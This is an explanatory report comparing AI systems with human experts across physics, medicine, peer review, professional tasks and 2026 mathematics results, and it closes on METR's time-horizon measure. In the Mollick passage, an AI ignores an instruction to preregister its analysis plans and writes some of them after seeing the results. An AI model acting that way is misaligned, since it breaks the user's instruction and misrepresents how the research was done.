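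The test marks only the final number, which can be right even when the argument is unsound. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PHYRD*, asked five models for full derivations and marked each part separately. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the five, got 88% of the parts right on 63 derivations from published papers, but completed only 68% of the derivations without a fault. Most of its faulty parts left out a step or stated a result without the argument the question asked for, rather than getting the algebra wrong. A second set of 43 problems each changed a condition in a published paper so that some of the original reasoning no longer applied. On these, giving the models tools for calculation and literature search cut calculation errors across all five from 123 to 67, but conceptual errors stayed about as common. Zhang and colleagues did not test Astra or have physicists attempt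 the problems.

AI did far worse less than two years earlier. In February 2025, *Theoretical Physics Benchmark (TPBench)* (Chung, Gao and colleagues, 2025) found that models left most research-level problems unsolved. On CritPt, a later set of unpublished problems aimed at new doctoral students, Gemini 3 Pro scored 9.1%, according to The Decoder. The jump from 9% to 98% probably overstates the progress somewhat. Chandra and colleagues point to recent work suggesting that some physics benchmarks mark answers inaccurately, although they also judged their own problems to be more advanced than CritPt's on average.

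### Medical diagnosis

In medicine, both AI and people were tested, but the people were not those best placed to do well. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) accompanied a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI agents act out a medical consultation. One agent questions the patient, another orders tests, and a third challenges the others' conclusions. Each simulated case starts with little more than the patient's first complaint, and the system has to decide what to ask and which tests to order.

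According to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing*, Microsoft's diagnostic AI, MAI-DxO, reached the right diagnosis in 83.2% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36.1% for generalist physicians. On 325 emergency cases that were more typical, it scored 80.3%, compared with 46.8% for the physicians. The tests it ordered cost an estimated third to half as much as those the physicians ordered.

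The doctors worked alone, with reference materials. UA.News' *Microsoft AI diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation* notes that specialists or whole teams usually handle cases as hard as the journal's, and the study included neither. The emergency cases are the fairer comparison, since generalists see such patients every day. AI's lead on those cases was smaller but still large, at 33 percentage points instead of 47.

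The human score also depends heavily on the rules. Microsoft AI's *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (2025) described an earlier version of the study, which used the same 304 cases. In that version, 21 physicians who could use neither search engines nor colleagues averaged 20%, according to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026). In the 2026 study, doctors with reference materials scored 36%, while the AI's score stayed in the low eighties. The two groups of doctors may have differed in other ways, but looking things up seems to help a lot. Consulting a cardiologist or a neurologist might help more, but neither version measured that.

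Most of the lead comes from the underlying language model. UA.News reports that OpenAI's GPT-5, with only a short prompt, got 78.9% of the hard cases right at an estimated cost of $8,400 a case. Microsoft's system raised the score by about four points and cut the cost by about $3,000 a case. Punto Informatico's *Microsoft sviluppa una Superintelligenza medica* reports that the newer GPT-5.5 gained more from the system, going from 72% to nearly 87%. Without the system, then, GPT-5.5 did worse on these cases than GPT-5.

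epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026) summarizes a separate study in *Science*, in which a much older model, OpenAI's o1 from 2024, also consistently outperformed physicians on several kinds of diagnostic reasoning, including real emergency cases. The synopsis recommends such models only as a second opinion until researchers have tested them on patients while they are receiving care. Microsoft plans a step in that direction with a Boston hospital, where consenting patients will use the system alongside their normal treatment and researchers will compare its recommendations with the doctors' decisions. None of these results cover the parts of a doctor's job beyond diagnosis from a case file.

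### Chemistry and graduate science questions

AI passed specialists on written science questions before it passed them on physics research problems. Margondai and colleagues report that when the GPQA test appeared in late 2023, the best model scored 39% and experts with doctorates in the relevant subject scored 65%. By 2025 the best model had overtaken the experts on the hardest version of the test, according to R&D World's summary of Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of AI. The same report found that the best models outperform human chemists on average on ChemBench, a chemistry test.

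ChemBench, like GPQA, covers more topics than any one specialist does and involves no laboratory work, so AI's lead here is again mainly in breadth of knowledge.

### Replicating papers and searching them

Models from the same period did badly when they tried to carry out pieces of research. *ReplicationBench* (Ye, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) turned results from 20 astrophysics papers into 111 tasks, mostly with the help of the papers' own authors. An agent got the paper with the answers removed, the data, and up to six hours. One of the easiest tasks is to count the stars in a catalogue that meet four conditions. One of the hardest is to use a paper's description to rebuild a method for calculating gravity between simulated particles, and to measure the method's error. Ye and colleagues estimated that an expert who had not written the paper would need a few minutes for the first kind of task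 and several weeks for the second.

The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, averaged 22%. Scores were much higher when only the best of several attempts counted, so the models could do many of the tasks but not reliably. No human group attempted the same tasks. The models were scored against the published results, and other astronomers working only from the paper might also miss some of them.

*PaperArena* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) tests a more common research task, combining information from research papers. Its 784 questions involve, for example, reading a result off a bar chart and comparing it with a baseline in another paper. The best system, a team of agents running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 38.8% overall and 18.5% on the hardest questions. Three doctoral candidates scored 83.5% on a subset of 200 questions, but they could use Google and GPT-4o, so their score is not for people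 working without AI. All the papers are about AI, and three doctoral candidates are a small sample of researchers.

In spring 2026, the AI Index cited both results as evidence that AI's abilities are uneven, and R&D World's summary contrasted them with the GPQA scores. But the results come from 2025 models, which are now several generations old. The agents that solved the physics problems in October 2026 could find a relevant paper, adapt its method, and write and run the code, which is much of what these two tests require. The gaps have probably narrowed a good deal since 2025. They may have closed, but new scores are needed to confirm that.

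### Reviewing other people's analyses

*Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review* (Lee, Szegda and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on reviewing research, a task with no answer key. The test used 72 statistical projects by graduate students at the University of Michigan, each of which fitted a model of a changing process, such as the spread of a disease, to data over time. About five fellow students had reviewed each project, and the instructor had checked their points, added more and published a combined review. Four versions of an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 then reviewed the same projects and could run the code.

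The agents raised only 32% to 36% of the points in the human reviews, depending on the version. They also found problems that the reviewers had missed, including code that ran without an error message but calculated the wrong thing. Some students had tested their model on simulated data while believing the data were real, and other projects had loaded their data in reverse order. The plain version of the agent raised six or seven major points per project that no human reviewer had mentioned.

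People raised 271 points that all four agents missed. About 29% concerned the argument, such as whether the conclusions followed from the evidence or added anything to earlier work, and another 28% concerned what a statistical result meant. The rest were mainly about poor figures and tables or specific changes that would have fixed a model. People were better at judging whether an analysis made sense, while the agents were better at catching faults in its code.

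Overlap with the human review is an imperfect measure of quality, because an agent could write an excellent review that shared no points with the human one. Two groups of human reviewers would not have raised identical points either, and Lee and colleagues had no second group for comparison. They cite earlier research in which AI feedback on journal papers overlapped with human reviews about as much as human reviews overlapped with one another.

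Instructions changed what the agents looked for. In one term's projects, a version with a checklist and notes from the course objected in about 13 of 16 cases that the students had not compared their model with a simple alternative, while the version without a checklist never did. But the total overlap barely changed, and the checklist did not fix the weakness on argument and interpretation. Sonnet 4.6 was not Anthropic's strongest model even in spring 2026, so the study is better evidence of which kinds of criticism were hard for AI than of how large the gap is now.

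### Professional work and law

The College Fix's *‘Far from human level’* (July 2026) reported that popular language models scored below 25% when researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, tested them on job tasks from more than 50 industries. How far that puts the models behind professionals depends on whether professionals score close to 100% on the same tasks or, say, 40%. The tests also predate GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2.

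OpenAI's GDPval compares AI directly with professionals on 1,320 tasks across 44 occupations. Each task ends in a finished piece of work. Professionals with an average of fourteen years' experience wrote the tasks, and professionals graded the results without knowing who had produced them. Margondai and colleagues report that the best model of 2025 matched or beat the human expert on just under half the tasks. Experts were therefore still slightly ahead, but the models' performance had roughly tripled in a generation, so this lead was unlikely to last long. The graders often disagreed, and OpenAI was testing its own products.

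GDPval and the Berkeley study need not conflict, because a model can match a professional half the time and still score badly against a demanding checklist if the professional would have scored badly too. GDPval leaves out the work of specifying the task, checking the result and fitting it into everything else the firm is doing. Margondai and colleagues make the same objection to the popular claim that AI does professional tasks a hundred times faster and more cheaply than people.

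The evidence on law is weaker. The AI Index reports that models score 60 to 90% on tests of tax, mortgage processing, corporate finance and legal reasoning, with as little as three percentage points separating the top 15 models on each test. Scores depended far more on the test than on the model. Without lawyers' scores on the same questions, a score of 90% could mean that AI is good at law or that the test is easy.

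### From simple errors to taste

Early in 2026, the best-known examples of AI's weaknesses were still mistakes on simple tasks. The AI Index reported that a model could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, while the best model on ClockBench, a test of reading analog clocks, was right only 50.1% of the time, against 90.1% for people. In February, a question about whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away spread online. R&D World reports that 42 of 53 models said to walk when asked once, although the car has to be there to be washed.

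By November, Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship who writes the newsletter One Useful Thing, thought the gaps had changed. He had early access to Claude Fable 5.2 and gave it several large jobs with very short instructions. He concluded that its performance was still uneven, but no longer mainly because of simple errors or invented facts, which made the unevenness harder to describe.

One job was to rebuild a literature course with 6,000 pages of reading that the poet W. H. Auden taught at the University of Michigan in 1941. Fable researched, wrote and designed a site covering the 35 major works on the list, and had other agents check its claims against the sources. Mollick found no major errors and thought the project would have taken people months. But the first version was a dull fifteen-week course with tests, and Fable's first attempt to liven it up was a children's game about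 ringing bells. It also confidently explained why a poem's rhythm or wording mattered without considering what Auden had said about them. Fable fixed each problem within minutes, but only after Mollick complained.

Mollick also asked for original research on entrepreneurship. Fable chose the question, found public data and wrote a paper estimating that registrations of new companies rose about 17% when Colorado cut its filing fee from $50 to $1, and fell about 17% when the United Kingdom raised its fee from £12 to £50. Later records of business activity showed no matching changes, which suggests that many of the extra companies did little business. Mollick rated the paper above what he would expect from second-year doctoral students, but not publishable as it stood. The paper was 182 pages long because Fable answered every criticism with a new analysis and never cut anything. Fable also did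 not publicly register its plans in advance, as Mollick had asked, and wrote some of them after seeing earlier results.

In the third job, Fable had to start a business that would earn $20,000 a year and take no more than 20 minutes of Mollick's time a month. After screening 22 ideas, it proposed a newsletter telling equipment salespeople which park and water projects local governments were planning. It then read the public agendas of 201 cities and counties to produce the first issues. Mollick would have been impressed to get the plan from a team of his MBA students. He stopped before launch, partly because he doubted the service would be worth paying for, so the trial covers planning a business but not running one.

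These are Mollick's own impressions, without a control group or blind marking. He compared AI with students, who are well below the level of the experts in the physics and medical studies. Still, his complaints resemble what Chandra and colleagues have seen in physics. They write that agents asked to propose new problems concentrate on details that people find uninteresting, and that agents are poor at switching from a problem that proves too hard to an easier one that is just as interesting. Physicists call this judgement taste. Chandra and colleagues have not measured it, and they acknowledge that other researchers may have had different experiences.

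Models have less trouble producing ideas than choosing among them. In *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity*, Mathur, Boscoboinik and colleagues (2026) asked models for as many distinct, sensible answers as possible to 155 open questions, such as how to detect a new fundamental force. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, gave around 18 answers per question, and between 31 and 35 when it could reason at length first. The strongest models produced many ideas on some questions and very few on others, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did well in condensed-matter physics but less well in nanoscience. Another AI model judged whether the ideas were coherent and different from the earlier ones on the list. The study didn't test whether a scientist would want to pursue any of them, and no scientists answered the same questions.

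### Answering questions and carrying out research

The table puts the main comparisons side by side, with the period of the models in the last column.

| Task | People | People's result | AI's result | Models from |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Physics calculations (Chandra and colleagues) | Specialists, on problems they contributed | Several first answers wrong | 49 of 50 right | Autumn 2026 |
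| Very hard diagnoses (IBTimes UK) | Generalists working alone | 36% | 83% | 2025–26 |
| Typical emergency diagnoses (IBTimes UK) | Generalists working alone | 47% | 80% | 2025–26 |
| Graduate science questions (R&D World) | Experts in the subject | 81% | 93% | 2025 |
| Finished professional work (Margondai and colleagues) | Experienced professionals | Better on just over half of tasks | As good or better on just under half | 2025 |
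| Questions across several papers (Wang and colleagues) | Three doctoral candidates with AI | 83.5% | 39% | 2025 |
| Replicating astrophysics papers (Ye and colleagues) | The original authors | Taken as correct | 22% | 2025 |
| Reviewing statistical analyses (Lee and colleagues) | Students and their instructor | Raised the reference points | Raised about a third of them | Spring 2026 |

AI tends to beat experts at answering questions and lose to them at carrying out research. Differences in date may explain part of this pattern, since the newest models appear only among AI's wins. But the pattern also held, at least in 2025, when comparing results from roughly the same date. That year, AI beat specialists by 12 points on science questions and lost to doctoral candidates by 45 points on questions that required working through several papers.

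But AI is not always good at closed questions. Every task in the astrophysics and paper-searching tests has a definite answer, and the models of 2025 still failed most of them. AI has also failed at simpler closed questions, such as reading a clock, and the one physics problem that Astra got wrong was closed too. It gave a curve and asked for an equation that would produce it. The research tasks of 2025 all required a long chain of steps, any of which could go wrong, but so did the 2026 physics problems, and Astra solved nearly all of those.

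Research has also produced some of AI's clearest successes. Chandra and colleagues note that AI agents have solved important open problems in mathematics, including the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. In the Michigan study, the agents found code errors that five students and an instructor had all missed. AI therefore already does part of a good reviewer's work better than at least this group of people.

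The late-2026 evidence best fits a division between carrying out a defined task and deciding what is worth doing, what a result means and what to leave out. Experts seem to lead on those decisions in physics, statistics and the humanities. The evidence for their lead is much weaker than the evidence for AI's lead in calculation or diagnosis. It consists of physicists' impressions, one professor's trials and a study of student projects with a model that was not the best available. None of these had scientists rank research problems without knowing whether a scientist or an AI agent had proposed them.

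## Is the lead even within one field? The case of mathematics

AI has advanced further in mathematics than in any other subject, so if people still lead mainly in deciding what is worth doing, mathematics should show it clearly. Theoretical computer science is included here because its practitioners also prove theorems, about what computers can and cannot do. Solving a stated problem is only one part of a mathematician's job. If AI is ahead at some parts and behind at others, "AI leads in mathematics" is not an accurate summary, and each part needs its own comparison.

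### From 5% to a saturated test

When Epoch AI launched Tier 4 of FrontierMath in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the problems. Fourteen months later, GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6%, including the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch AI then declared the tier saturated. Like the physics test, FrontierMath grades only final answers.

First Proof, a project that began early in 2026, asked AI systems to show their reasoning. In its second round, which reported on 10 June, the organisers gave four systems ten research problems that mathematicians had recently solved but not yet published, according to Gulf News' *Elite maths trial shows AI still falls short of top human problem-solvers*. Anonymous experts in each area marked the answers. The best system scored 6 out of 10. Castelvecchi (2026) reported in *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* that this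 fell short of top mathematicians.

That verdict was out of date within months, as AI systems settled a series of questions that mathematicians had been stuck on for decades. It was also less clear than it looked, because the organisers chose problems that somebody had already solved. This set the human score at 10 out of 10 before the test began, even though no single mathematician had solved them all. Open problems are biased against humans, since everyone who has tried one has failed. Working out the models' success rate on open problems would also require knowing how many they tried and failed to solve. A fair comparison would need problems chosen before any person or machine had attempted them.

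AI's main results came between 20 May and 20 November 2026. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, calls this period the craziest six months in the history of mathematics.

| Date in 2026 | Result | AI system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 May | Unit distance conjecture (1946) disproved | Internal OpenAI model |
| July | Counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in higher dimensions | Claude Fable |
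| 1 August | Ten open problems solved together | Early version of OpenAI's Astra |
| September | Navier–Stokes problem solved | OpenAI |
| 6 October | Hundreds of results, including the Unique Games Conjecture (2002) | OpenAI |
| 26 October | Exponential Time Hypothesis refuted | OpenAI, and separately Anthropic's Claude |
| 20 November | Riemann hypothesis (1859) proved | Claude, with Levent Alpöge |

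### What the models did and what people did

The Unique Games Conjecture concerns problems whose best solution takes too long to find, so people settle for one that is nearly the best. Many such problems have a standard method that guarantees how close its solution will be to the best one. The conjecture implies that improving on this guarantee even slightly is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are easy to check.

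OpenAI's model wrote the proof and the paper, and a Lean certificate accompanies them. The day after the release, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that people apparently still understood almost none of the new proofs. The human contribution came earlier, when Subhash Khot posed the problem and others spent more than twenty years developing tools around it.

Some mathematicians were close to important results of their own. Dor Minzer of MIT had worked on related questions for seven years when he heard a rumour on 11 September that OpenAI had a proof. Three days later he and two doctoral students posted a 95-page paper, according to 虎嗅网's *7年心血恐被AI抢先，数学家带两名中国博士生，3天赶出95页论文* (2026), a Chinese account of the race. They had proved the 4-to-1 games conjecture, a weaker relative of OpenAI's result. Their work implies that even when three colours are enough to colour a network so that no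 two linked points match, finding a valid colouring with any fixed larger number of colours is NP-hard.

The Exponential Time Hypothesis is about a puzzle called 3-SAT. Suppose a host has a long list of conditions such as "Ann comes, or Bob comes, or Carl stays at home", and wants to know whether any guest list satisfies them all. The hypothesis held that in the worst cases the time needed grows exponentially, so that adding some fixed number of guests always doubles the work. Many other results in computer science assumed this. The new algorithms are faster than the hypothesis allows. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* (2026) explains that they still leave open the larger question of P versus NP, which is whether every problem with easily checked solutions can also be solved efficiently.

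Anthropic wrote in its October paper, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, that an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm without human input. OpenAI's refutation came with a Lean proof. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow reported that researchers posted simpler proofs within days, so here people mainly improved on an existing result.

A human was involved throughout the work on the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge worked with Claude for about six weeks, steering the search towards certain approaches while Claude proposed and developed the arguments, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). By his own account, Claude far outpaced him near the end, and he doesn't yet understand all of the proof. Even so, this result, unlike other recent ones, seems to have needed the expertise of the person guiding the model, according to Quanta Magazine's weekly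 column *Transformation*. Many mathematicians regard it as a preview of "centaur science", in which people and machines make discoveries that neither could make alone, according to Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*.

That may be right, but most of the evidence is Alpöge's four-page note. To find out how much he contributed, someone would have to test how far the same model gets with a less expert partner or with none.

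Alessandro Maria Masullo has drafted a rival proof without AI. Williams reports that Masullo had shown the 900-page draft to other mathematicians months before Alpöge's announcement. It is unfinished, and Datta (2026), in *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle*, notes gaps in the logic. If Masullo can fill them, a person working in the traditional way will have proved the same result at about the same time as AI did.

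### A record that people took back

An elliptic curve here is an equation of the form y² = x³ + Ax + B. Number theorists look for its rational points, where x and y are both whole numbers or fractions. They can find new points from known ones by drawing a line through two of them, finding where it meets the curve again, and reflecting that point across the x-axis. The curve's rank is the number of independent starting points needed to reach all the rest. Nobody knows whether ranks have an upper limit, so mathematicians compete to find curves of ever higher rank.

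The record stood at 28 from 2006 until 2024, when Noam Elkies and Zev Klagsbrun found a curve of rank at least 29. They used the same surface as the 2006 search, according to the Simons Collaboration's *Record breaking elliptic curve* (2024). The surface supplies a family of curves with 17 independent points each. They picked out promising curves from the family, searched those for more points, and found one with another 12.

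Alpöge and the cryptographer Ava Howell then used an internal version of Claude to find a curve of rank at least 30, which appeared on 20 August 2026, and one of rank at least 31, which appeared three days later, according to Epoch AI's *Elliptic Curves over Q of Large Rank*. Alpöge and Howell know the subject well, but their prompt was relatively simple, according to Bischoff's *AI steals mathematicians’ record for most complicated curve*. By 17 October, Elkies and Klagsbrun, now working with Samuel Li, had retaken the record and raised it to 32, according to the mathematics blogger theHigherGeometer (2026).

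In November *Quanta Magazine* attributed the whole rise from 29 to 32 to AI-assisted searches with a technique that Elkies pioneered in 2006. If so, AI made an existing search much faster without adding a new idea. But while every known curve of rank above 24 before the summer of 2026 seems to have come from the surface that Elkies used, Alpöge and Howell's curves come from a different family, according to *An elliptic K3 surface X/Q(t) with Mordell-Weil rank 17, I* (2026). The pair had not disclosed their method when that paper appeared in August. They may have applied Elkies's technique to a different family, and choosing that family could have taken some ingenuity.

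The record for the rank of an elliptic curve is still a good example of AI and experts overtaking each other with similar tools. Going from 28 to 29 took 18 years, and going from 31 to 32 took about eight weeks. But finding more record curves cannot prove that ranks are unlimited, so the searches have not addressed the question that makes the records interesting.

### The parts of a mathematician's work

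AI's lead is largest in finding proofs and counterexamples. The unit distance problem is to find the most pairs of points that can lie exactly one unit apart among a given number of points on a plane. Paul Erdős conjectured that a slightly skewed square grid is close to the best arrangement. OpenAI's model found a better one, which gains roughly 1% more pairs each time the number of points doubles, according to The Decoder's *The first AI proof worthy of math's top journal landed*.

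The tools came from algebraic number theory, which specialists had thought unlikely to help with plane geometry. The model kept the scale fixed and moved to richer and richer number systems. The obvious approach, taking larger and larger pieces of one richer number system, gives Erdős's estimate again.

Thomas Bloom, a mathematician who wrote part of a companion paper, explained why nobody had found this earlier. A person would have had to spend a lot of time on the problem, suspect that Erdős was wrong, think of translating the grid into number fields, and know a specialised theory well enough to make the idea work. Many mathematicians meet one or two of these conditions, but hardly anyone meets all four.

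AI has gone against expert opinion on other problems too. OpenAI's October solution to the unitary synthesis problem, a question in quantum computing that Aaronson and Greg Kuperberg posed in 2007, is the opposite of what most specialists expected. Still, the kind of problem matters. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026), AI's greatest mathematical successes up to August were answers to Erdős's questions, and researchers were studying what made those questions unusual.

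Machines now check proofs, but mostly without AI. Lean's proof checker is conventional software that applies fixed logical rules. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* describes it as very different from a language model, so using it to check a language model's work isn't circular. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes the verification process. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code and obtained the same raw proof. Two programs confirmed that the theorem it proves is exactly the Riemann hypothesis as it appears in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Several independent checkers then went through the proof, including two that people have formally proved sound.

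Human judgement is still needed for one step, checking that a formal statement means what mathematicians intend. A computer can confirm only that a proof establishes the statement as written. Experts carefully vetted Mathlib's version of the Riemann hypothesis well before anyone had a proof, but an obscure conjecture translated into Lean in a hurry gets less scrutiny.

Checking a proof without Lean gives less assurance that it is correct, and not all of OpenAI's October results had Lean certificates. 虎嗅网 reports that the day after releasing 722 manuscripts, the company withdrew three and patched fourteen because of sign errors. Those seventeen are about 2% of the total, and they include only the mistakes found within a day. In May, by contrast, nine outside mathematicians had verified and shortened the unit distance proof before OpenAI announced it.

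There is much less evidence on how well models choose problems. People posed every named problem in the table, and most of them were famous long before language models existed. That doesn't show that models would choose badly, because a company that wants recognition for its model has good reason to try it on a famous problem. The closest thing to a test is how working mathematicians use AI. Vasiliy Neckrasov, a doctoral student who pays $200 a month for OpenAI's Codex and uses it to fill gaps in proofs, starts with a picture of the project and the methods it needs, then tells the model which approach to follow. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* describes him as the heaviest user among more than 20 mathematicians its reporter interviewed that summer.

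The most contested question is whether AI can build theories. A theory supplies concepts that make new questions possible, as negative numbers made it possible to subtract three from two. OpenAI's October results included a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. Hindustan Times reports that Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, found that OpenAI's proof combined many things people had already toyed with, but his first impression of Alpöge and Claude's proof was that it used "completely different ingredients". His colleague James Maynard thinks it is too early to tell how much of it is conceptually new.

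The Unique Games proof is better evidence of invention. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for many years, told Aaronson, her husband, that this one relies on a bizarre new code unlike those that researchers in the area normally use. A new construction becomes part of a theory only when other people find uses for it, and nobody has had time to do that yet.

UCLA mathematician Terence Tao said in March that people prize problems like the Riemann hypothesis partly because they expect a solution to require a new kind of mathematics or an unsuspected connection. Once specialists understand the proof, they will know whether Claude found either of these or whether existing methods were enough.

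AI does worst at explaining its results. Moshkovitz said the Unique Games paper was so badly written that nobody could read it without AI help. Moshkovitz also said that it included irrelevant citations and appealed to earlier work while ignoring known obstacles. Claude's description of the Riemann proof in ordinary language ran to more than 250,000 pages, and Alpöge called it unreadable "slop" and decided not to publish it. The outline he did publish made no sense to experts, and one told Quanta Magazine that the Lean code was the only reason to take it seriously.

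Some of the difficulty comes from length alone, and that part may not last. Datta reports that one team has already compressed the 17 million lines of Lean to about 76,000. At 40 lines a page, that is about 1,900 pages, which is still daunting but possible for a person to read.

AI is better at tutoring than at writing. When Moshkovitz asked Astra for the main properties of the central construction in the Unique Games proof, it gathered them from claims throughout the paper. Neckrasov used to face a 500-page textbook without knowing whether it would help, and now asks a model which results he needs. The models seem able to answer the questions people ask, but much less able to judge what a reader needs to be told. Mollick found something similar when Claude taught poetry and wrote economics.

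It therefore seems better to compare AI with humans by activity than by subject, because AI's standing differs more between finding a proof and explaining it than between branches of mathematics. Within six months AI solved major problems in geometry, number theory, fluid equations and the theory of computation, but its explanations were poor in at least two of these areas.

### Is a count of theorems the right measure?

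Mathematicians disagree about where this leads. Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in July 2026 and announced that he was joining OpenAI's safety team, told Understanding AI he was confident that AI would very soon be far better than people at what professional mathematicians currently do. He gave little weight to the idea that theory-building would remain beyond AI, because people had said the same about contest problems and then about research. That record is a good reason to distrust claims that AI will never do something, but it is weaker evidence about how soon AI will be able to build theories, because the earlier tasks all involved problems with clear answers.

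Yu Deng, who won a Fields Medal at the same time, expects AI to help mathematicians more than replace them, with people supplying new theories and frameworks and AI handling technical details. Deng also expects the definition of a technical detail to expand as AI improves. Jordan Ellenberg, also a mathematician, made the same point in a 2014 book, writing that mathematicians will reclassify as computation whatever computers take over.

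The autumn results make the simplest form of this view harder to believe, since few people would have called the Unique Games Conjecture a technical detail in July. Alpöge's steering of Claude and the simplified 3-SAT proofs fit the view better. But a definition that expands to include whatever AI can do is compatible with almost any outcome. It predicts that people will find something else to do, but not that they will do it better than AI.

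Four months after Deng and Tsimerman gave their views in July, the mathematician Kit Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, described the proof as the moment people realised AI had overtaken them in arguably the most difficult kind of mental work.

Others think counting theorems is the wrong measure. Counts of the 6 October release differ, with Aaronson mentioning 372 huge results, Williams 706 significant ones and 虎嗅网 722 manuscripts. The deeper objection goes back to William Thurston, who argued in 1994 that mathematicians work to help people understand and think about mathematics. Early in his career he had quickly proved a string of dramatic theorems about foliations, a topic in geometry, but had explained the ideas behind them poorly. Other researchers left the area, and it died out. Tao warned in the summer of 2026 that a major result no human could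 understand or explain was very close. After the Riemann proof, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who helped to verify it, said mathematicians knew the proof was correct without knowing what it was.

One reading of this view is that AI does not explain mathematics well. That gap is real, but AI could close it, as Tsimerman expects. Researchers could measure it by giving mathematicians a person's explanation and a model's, then testing what they learned from each.

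It may instead describe a goal that AI cannot achieve on people's behalf, however capable it is. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto imagines a library containing a proof of every theorem, with excellent guides to explain them. Litt thinks mathematicians would be thrilled and would start asking questions at once, because they would still have to do the work of understanding the answers. Litt's version is about goals, since the aim of understanding remains even when there is no gap in ability left. Mathematicians also didn't invent this position in response to AI's success, since Thurston's essay is more than thirty years old.

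Litt and Tsimerman can therefore both be right. AI might surpass people at every mathematical task while people continue to do mathematics to understand it, much as they still play chess. But then the argument from understanding gives no reason to think that people will keep a lead in anything. It also matters less to those who use mathematics without studying it. An engineer who needs a faster algorithm usually does not need to know why it works, so a correct method that nobody understands would be nearly as good for that purpose.

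## How long a task can AI complete in different kinds of work?

Counting theorems works only in mathematics, so comparing AI across kinds of work requires a common unit. METR's time horizon measures tasks by how long they take a skilled person. In November 2026 Kinniment and colleagues reported that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours, more than three working days. In the same month the technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, calculated from company data that AI agents inside OpenAI and Google succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of about 9 to 16 minutes. Both figures can be right because they are based on different success rates, different tasks and different people's completion times.

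### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR first pays people to attempt its tasks, which are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. These testers are professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average, and they generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. According to emptysqua.re's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a summary of the original study, the testers earned extra for speed or success. An attempt counted as a failure if the tester gave up, submitted a wrong answer or ran out of time after eight hours.

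METR defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the times testers took to complete it successfully. If one tester finishes in one hour and another in four, METR counts the task as two hours long, rather than the two and a half that an ordinary average would give, so a single slow tester has less influence. AI agents then attempt each task six times, and METR fits a curve that predicts success from task length.

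P(success) = S(β × log₂(h / t))

Here t is the task's length, S is the same S-shaped function that Epoch AI uses for its index, and β is how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is h, because when t equals h the logarithm is 0 and the predicted success rate is 50%. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the predicted success rate is 80%.

On METR's original tasks, the slope β averaged about 0.6. A model with that slope and a 50% horizon of one hour should succeed on 35% of two-hour tasks and on 80% of tasks that take a person about 12 minutes. Its 80% horizon is about a fifth of its 50% horizon, and a flatter curve would widen this gap.

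The horizon measures how hard the tasks are, though people often take it to be the length of time an AI system can work on its own. METR says that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems do not make a thousand-hour task, since a thousand people could do them in parallel. A long task in METR's sense is something like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new fault that only someone who remembers the earlier ones can understand.

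A horizon based on a 50% success rate also averages over large differences between software tasks of similar length. GPT-5, from 2025, had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### Why human time can serve as a common scale

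Ordinary benchmarks can't show a long trend because they soon saturate and the next test has different units. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that nobody has built a test with questions easy enough for GPT-2, which could barely write a coherent paragraph in 2019, and hard enough for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which wrote complex programs in 2025. METR combined three sets of tasks, the shortest taking people about a second and the longest many hours, and measured them all by human time. Human time also allows comparison between fields, since a mathematics problem and a programming job can each take a competent person an hour.

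The method assumes that tasks which take people longer are also harder for AI. This held well for METR's own tasks. In its March 2025 paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, the models of the day succeeded almost every time on tasks that took people less than four minutes, and less than 10% of the time on tasks that took more than about four hours. One likely reason is that long tasks have more steps. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete 14 steps in a row about half the time, and 28 steps about a quarter of the time.

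The assumption fails where longer tasks don't require more steps. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions correctly about videos shorter than two minutes and 67% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extrapolating that decline would give a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes, but this isn't a good measure of the model's ability, because a question about a long film may need only two or three moments from it. Price didn't work as a measure of difficulty either. On a set of freelance programming jobs, the success rate of OpenAI's o1 had no significant relationship with how much the client had paid.

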